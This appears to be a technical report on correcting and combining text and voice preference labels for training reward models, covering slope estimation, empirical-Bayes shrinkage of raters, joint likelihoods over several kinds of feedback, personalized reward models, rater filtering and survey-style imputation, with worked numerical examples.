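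A developer can also estimate the slope by hand. Suppose that on the shared pairs, the log-odds of choosing the better answer average 2.0 in text (88% of raters) and 0.5 in voice (62%). The estimated slope is the ratio of the two, 4. If 60% of listeners chose the winner in a pair with only voice labels, the log-odds are 0.4, and the estimate on the text scale is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The developer would then expect 83% of readers to choose the same answer.

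With 500 independent labels per channel on the shared pairs, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.7 to 5.9, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.4 for the corrected log-odds. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the uncorrected log-odds of 0.4, which the correction also multiplies by 4.

If the developer uses the readers' majority to decide which answer is better, and then compares how often readers and listeners chose that answer, chance will make the readers look more decisive. Suppose both answers in every pair are equally good and nine people in each channel choose at random. The readers' favourite will get 64% of the readers' votes on average, because it is by definition the answer most of them chose, but only 50% of the listeners'. The voice channel would seem to have a slope of 0 even though the channels are identical. To avoid this, the developer can pick the better answer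 with half of the readers' labels and measure the slope with the other half, or fit the whole model at once.

The conversion from 0.4 to 1.6 also assumes that the ratio is the same for every pair. Suppose readers have log-odds of 2 on all the shared pairs, while listeners have 1 on recipes and 0 on factual questions. With equal numbers of each, the listeners' average is 0.5 and the ratio is again 4. But for a recipe with voice log-odds of 0.4, the right figure is 0.8, not 1.6. For a factual question, the voice labels contain no information to scale up. The developer should therefore plot the voice log-odds of each shared pair against its text log-odds. If the ratio is constant, the points will scatter around a straight line through the origin.

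Inattention can bend that line. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of raters who put in less than full effort. In one, effort changes the slope. In the other, the rater sometimes judges properly and otherwise picks an answer at random. The table shows how often raters pick the better answer under each model if effort is halved.

| True gap | Slope of 0.5 | Random choice half the time |
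|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 92% | 75% |

The two models make almost the same predictions for close pairs but differ a lot on lopsided ones. A voice channel in which some people say "the second one" without listening will never produce near-unanimous verdicts, however bad the losing answer is. A slope estimated on close pairs would then underestimate large gaps between answers. Adding a few pairs with an obviously bad answer to the bridging sample would show which model fits.

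*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and lets the slope vary between comparisons with the label's likely reliability. The paper notes that this amounts to weighting the labels differently. When the model still scores both answers equally, a label with a slope of 2 changes the scores four times as much as one with a slope of 0.5. For voice labels, the slope could depend on background noise or on whether the user heard both answers to the end. This relaxes the assumption of a constant ratio, but the developer then has to predict reliability from something other than the verdict.

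The direct evidence for estimating slopes still comes from simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. Neither a slope nor a general bias, such as one towards the second answer, can reproduce a preference that reverses on some prompts. The developer can add terms for features such as length, but has to think of the right features first.

### Partial pooling of raters and prompts

With many raters, the developer could estimate a separate correction for each one, but a rater who has given only six ratings may look generous by chance. Partial pooling moves each rater's estimate part of the way towards the average, and further when the rater has supplied less data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, applies this old statistical technique to reward models.

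The method starts from a reward model trained on everyone's preferences. For each rater, it fits a straight line that converts the model's reward into that person's score out of 100. The height of the line is the rater's offset, or leniency, and its steepness shows how many points the rater adds per unit of reward. The method then multiplies the difference between each estimate and the average by a weight:

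w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of raters' true offsets, and V is the variance that chance adds to the estimate for one rater. V falls as that rater supplies more ratings. With τ² = 36 and V = 20, the weight is 36/(36 + 20), or about 0.64. If a rater's scores seem to run 10 points above the average, the method lowers them by about 6.4 points and treats the other 3.6 as chance.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM. The estimated τ² for offsets was 115.7, so raters typically differed from the average by about 11 points. Individual scores typically differed from the fitted line by 23.5 points. These figures give a weight of about 0.56 for a rater with six ratings and 0.93 for one with sixty. The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting scores that were not used to fit the method.

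| Conversion from reward to score | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| No conversion | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Each rater's line moved towards the average | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters. Fitting a fully separate line for each rater reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately. The improvement from partial pooling fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when he predicted whole conversations left out of the fitting. On PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings, the error fell by 9.66%.

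These gains are weak evidence that the correction helps with preference labels. Correcting only the offsets on PRISM reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the steepness reduced it by 0.74%. The offset is a rater's general leniency, which cancels when the same person compares two answers. The reward model therefore ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction. Raj proves that this share can't change as long as every rater's line slopes upwards, because a rising line preserves the order of the answers. On MultiPref, whose labels are five-point preferences rather than scores, the error fell by only 0.47%, compared with the 18% forecast by a formula that had predicted the other gains well.

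The correction reduced the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the size of the reward gaps, by an average of 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so the benefit came from a minority of cases. The improvement more likely comes from differences in steepness than from raters with unusual offsets, which is the explanation Raj gives. An offset adds the same amount to both answers in a pair, so it doesn't change the gap between them.

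Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new chatbots on them. Accuracy on people left out of training rose by 8.8 points for one model, in a single run, and by an average of 12.9 points for another. These results are more relevant to training than the error in predicting scores, but they would support the method only if the test pairs kept the labels that people gave them.

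Partial pooling also makes some estimates worse. With about three ratings per rater, it did worse than a single line fitted to all raters, and it did better only with five or more. Even on the full data, predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that people from under-represented groups may be among those with few ratings. If so, the method will treat their unusual scores as noise.

PEBS is hard to apply to channels mainly because there are only two or three of them. It estimates τ² from more than a thousand raters, whereas two channels give a single difference, which is too little to show how much channels vary in general. If the method instead treats all raters alike, and 90% of them read while 10% listen, it will pull a listener with few ratings towards an average made up mostly of readers. A better version would pull each rater towards the average of their own channel and estimate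 the channel averages from a bridging sample.

There are enough prompts for partial pooling to work, and Broukhim and colleagues' results can be used for a rough calculation. The difference between listeners' and readers' score gaps varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 12.93 points, so τ² is about 167. If chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 14, V is 196 and the weight is 0.46. The gap between the two answers about fishes shifted by 67 points, which partial pooling would reduce to 31. Partial pooling gives a sensible estimate for prompts in the bridging sample. For any other prompt, the best guess is still the average shift of 1.7 points, unless some feature of the prompt predicts its shift.

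### One reward with a likelihood for each kind of feedback

The next methods give each kind of feedback its own probability formula and use all the feedback to learn the same reward, rather than putting every label on one scale before training. They follow Jeon and colleagues' proposal for robots. Baur and colleagues turned this proposal into an algorithm that can handle larger problems.

In *MAVRL*, a neural network estimates the reward for each action along with a margin of uncertainty. Each training step draws possible rewards from within that margin and calculates how probable the feedback would be under them. This calculation uses a Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons, the cut-offs described above for ratings, and separate formulas for demonstrations and stop signals. The algorithm adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the network to increase the total. Where there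 is little feedback, a penalty keeps the estimates close to a neutral starting point. Another term keeps the rewards consistent with the estimates of long-run success that the formulas for demonstrations and stop signals require.

Baur and colleagues tested the algorithm on three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 100 is roughly what training on the true reward achieves. In a grid world called grid_cliff, combining all four kinds of feedback scored 100, while training a separate reward model on each kind and averaging the results scored 54.9. Separately trained models can produce rewards on different scales, so a plain average gives the most weight to the model with the largest numbers.

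Metz and colleagues averaged separate reward models for six simulated kinds of feedback, and also tried giving less weight to uncertain models. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on one simulated walking robot, HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single kind on another, Walker2d. Together with Baur and colleagues' comparison, this is a reason to fit one reward model to both text and voice labels instead of averaging a separate model for each.

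Baur and colleagues also tested the effect of using the wrong formula for one kind of feedback. In two grid worlds, they made the simulated comparisons noisier than the algorithm assumed, then altered each of the other kinds of feedback in a similar way. With all four kinds available, the model kept at least 90% of its original performance when the errors were in the comparisons, ratings or stop signals, while a model trained on one kind alone could fall to 10%. But errors in the demonstrations cut the combined model's performance to between 38% and 50%. The averages come from only ten runs and are imprecise. A developer with two channels would also have only one other source to compensate for a bad one, whereas the simulations had three.

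The method still requires a choice about how much each kind of feedback counts, although the paper presents it as removing that need. Each formula contains noise settings that determine how much influence its labels have, and Baur and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set or estimate them.

When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback constant in the grid worlds, using one informative kind often worked better than dividing the total among several. A company with a fixed budget might likewise learn more from additional typed labels than from a first batch of spoken ones.

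Typed and spoken comparisons resemble each other more than demonstrations and stop signals do, but the approach is still useful when spoken labels have their own source of error. Suppose transcription software records the wrong answer in 10% of verdicts. If 95% of listeners prefer answer A, A will win 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the logged comparisons. Fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to that figure gives a reward gap of 1.8, while the listeners' real choices imply 2.9. A formula that includes the error rate gives the right gap, and the developer can estimate the rate by having people check a sample of recordings.

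These methods assume that the same reward underlies every label. If listeners like short answers and readers don't, the methods will fit a compromise reward that explains both sets of choices as well as possible but describes neither group's preferences.

### Separate reward models that share what they learn

When the preferences themselves differ, the developer can give each channel its own reward model. Training two models independently would leave the voice model with few labels. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, therefore split the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person or group:

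reward for group i = θ_i · ψ(answer)

The function ψ, trained on all the labels, turns an answer into a short list of numbers, which might roughly capture accuracy, warmth and length. The weights θ_i represent how much group i cares about each number, and are trained only on that group's labels. As Liu and colleagues explain, finding the weights when ψ is fixed is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' numbers, which requires far less data than training a whole language model.

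In the earlier example, where only listeners penalize length, pooling gave equal scores to a better answer and a shorter one. With separate weights on length, the text model scores the better answer higher by 1 and the voice model scores the shorter one higher by 1, which is correct for both groups.

Park and colleagues prove that sharing the list reduces the number of labels needed if the true rewards have this form and the groups' weights vary enough to cover every dimension of the list. Two channels with one set of weights each can cover at most two dimensions, so the guarantee would not apply to a longer list. Giving each rater their own weights, and modeling the channel as a shift in those weights, could supply the needed variety.

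If each rater has too few labels for this, Park and colleagues suggest sorting raters into clusters. The algorithm assigns each rater to the cluster whose reward model best explains their choices, and fits each model to the labels from its cluster. With more clusters, each model fits its raters better but has fewer labels to learn from.

The available test on real raters is weak. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into two clusters. A single reward model predicted their choices correctly 52.1% of the time, and the two cluster models 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so none of the models had learned much. There is also no separate figure for the single model's accuracy on each cluster, and one group may have been easier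 to predict.

The clusters may be partly due to chance. To look for similar raters, Shashidhar and colleagues learned a list of numbers for each person and compared the lists on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). With eight numbers per person, they highlight pairs with similarities of 0.80 and −0.88. If the lists were random, about two of the 210 pairs among 21 people would have a similarity of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8.

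The developer can record which channel each label came from, so channels don't need to be discovered in this way. If a separate set of voice weights predicts new voice labels better than the shared weights with a different slope, the developer can use each model for its own product. Otherwise, the extra model mostly adds noise. For a single chatbot that serves both groups, Park and colleagues analyse several rules for combining the rewards. They also consider people who exaggerate their feedback to pull the result towards their own view, as some users of online rating sites do.

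### Filtering and downweighting raters

Removing unreliable raters is simpler than any of these models, and it works when those raters choose at random. But they are hard to identify, and many projects do it by comparing each rater with the majority, so they mistake minority views for carelessness.

Suppose 100 raters all label carefully, and 70 prefer detailed answers while 30 prefer short ones. The log-odds in favour of detail are 0.85. If a filter based on agreement with the majority removes half of the minority, 70 of the remaining 85 raters prefer detail and the log-odds rise to 1.54, nearly doubling the apparent strength of the preference. If most of the 30 were voice users, the filter has also unintentionally removed much of the channel difference.

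Checking whether people agree with themselves is fairer, but careful raters can look inconsistent when the answers they compare are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who judges the same pair twice will make the same choice 53% of the time if the reward gap is 0.5, and 91% of the time if it is 3. If voice prompts are mostly small talk with similar answers, a rule requiring 80% consistency will remove far more voice raters than text raters. The developer should instead compare each person's consistency with the consistency expected under the model for the pairs they judged.

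Downweighting is less drastic because it keeps an erratic rater's labels but reduces their influence. The rater gets a low slope, which the developer can estimate along with the model's other parameters. But a rater who consistently prefers short answers will still appear erratic if the model cannot represent that preference, so the developer should account for differences in what raters prefer before treating the remaining variation as noise.

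A model can also learn how best to use each person's answers. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered on an 11-point scale. They split the group roughly in half and tried to predict one half's answers from those of a few people in the other. A trained model needed 54% fewer people than a simple form of averaging to reach the same accuracy. With the answers condensed to five points, it needed 44% fewer, and with two points it had almost no advantage.

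These were survey answers from one channel, and the study did not collect the coarser answers separately. Still, the result suggests that a developer who records only "the second one" or a yes-or-no verdict gives a sophisticated method little information to use. Asking "much better or slightly better?" would provide more.

### Imputing the answer a person would have given in the other mode

Survey researchers can correct for mode differences by adjusting the answers while keeping every respondent. Kolenikov and Kennedy, in *Mode Effect Analysis and Adjustment in a Split-Sample Mixed-Mode Web/CATI Survey*, compared two ways of correcting a survey conducted by web and telephone. Regression estimates the effect of the mode while holding demographics and other variables constant. Imputation treats the answer that a telephone respondent would have given on the web as a missing value and fills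 it in. Kolenikov (2014), in *Do-It-Yourself Multiple Imputation*, describes the less accurate answers as partially missing data, since they still provide some information about what the person would have answered otherwise.

The method assumes that each choice reflects a hidden utility, as economists' models of choice do. For a preference label, the utility would be answer A's reward minus answer B's, plus the channel's bias and a random element for that person on that occasion. The person picks A if the total is above zero. To impute the text label for a spoken choice, the developer draws a random element consistent with that choice, removes the voice bias and checks whether the total is above zero.

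Suppose two answers are equally good and speaking adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the shorter one. About 60% of listeners choose the short answer, compared with 50% of readers. Everyone who chose the long answer when listening would also have chosen it in text. Of those who chose the short answer, about 83% (50/60) would have chosen it anyway, so the method switches roughly one in six of their labels. When the short answer is much better, the method switches very few labels, because most listeners would have preferred that answer without the bias. This improves on the earlier correction, which reversed a random sixth of all votes for short answers.

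Because the draws are random, the researcher repeats the process several times and analyses each completed dataset. Rubin's rules, a standard set of formulas, average the results and add the variation between datasets to the margin of error. A developer would have to train a reward model on each dataset, which is expensive for a large model.

Imputation also suits preference labels poorly for a more basic reason. To know how many labels to switch for a pair, the developer needs the reward gap, which the labels were meant to reveal. A developer who already has a model with rewards and a voice-bias term can train on the original labels with that term included. Imputation then adds random noise to the same information. It makes sense in surveys because one organisation prepares the data and many researchers use them for different purposes. The nearest equivalent is a company that wants to publish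 a mixed dataset for developers whose training software has no setting for the channel.

Imputed labels also reflect any mistake in the model that produced them, such as correcting every prompt for a bias that exists only for recipes. Estimating a separate bias for many kinds of prompts risks finding some that are due to chance. Kolenikov's survey had 363 variables to check for mode effects, and at the usual 5% significance level about 18 would appear to have one even if none did. He corrected for the number of tests, and a developer looking for channel effects in dozens of prompt categories should do the same.

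Survey researchers also judge these corrections by a different standard. Brassell, Dayton and colleagues, for example, compared three adjustment methods with ordinary weighting on health outcomes from a 2017 survey in New York City. An organisation running such a survey wants changes in its published figures to reflect changes in health, not a change of survey mode. A correction can meet that standard by getting the overall percentage right, but that is not enough for a reward model. To check the corrected preferences pair by pair, the developer needs new labels from the other channel.
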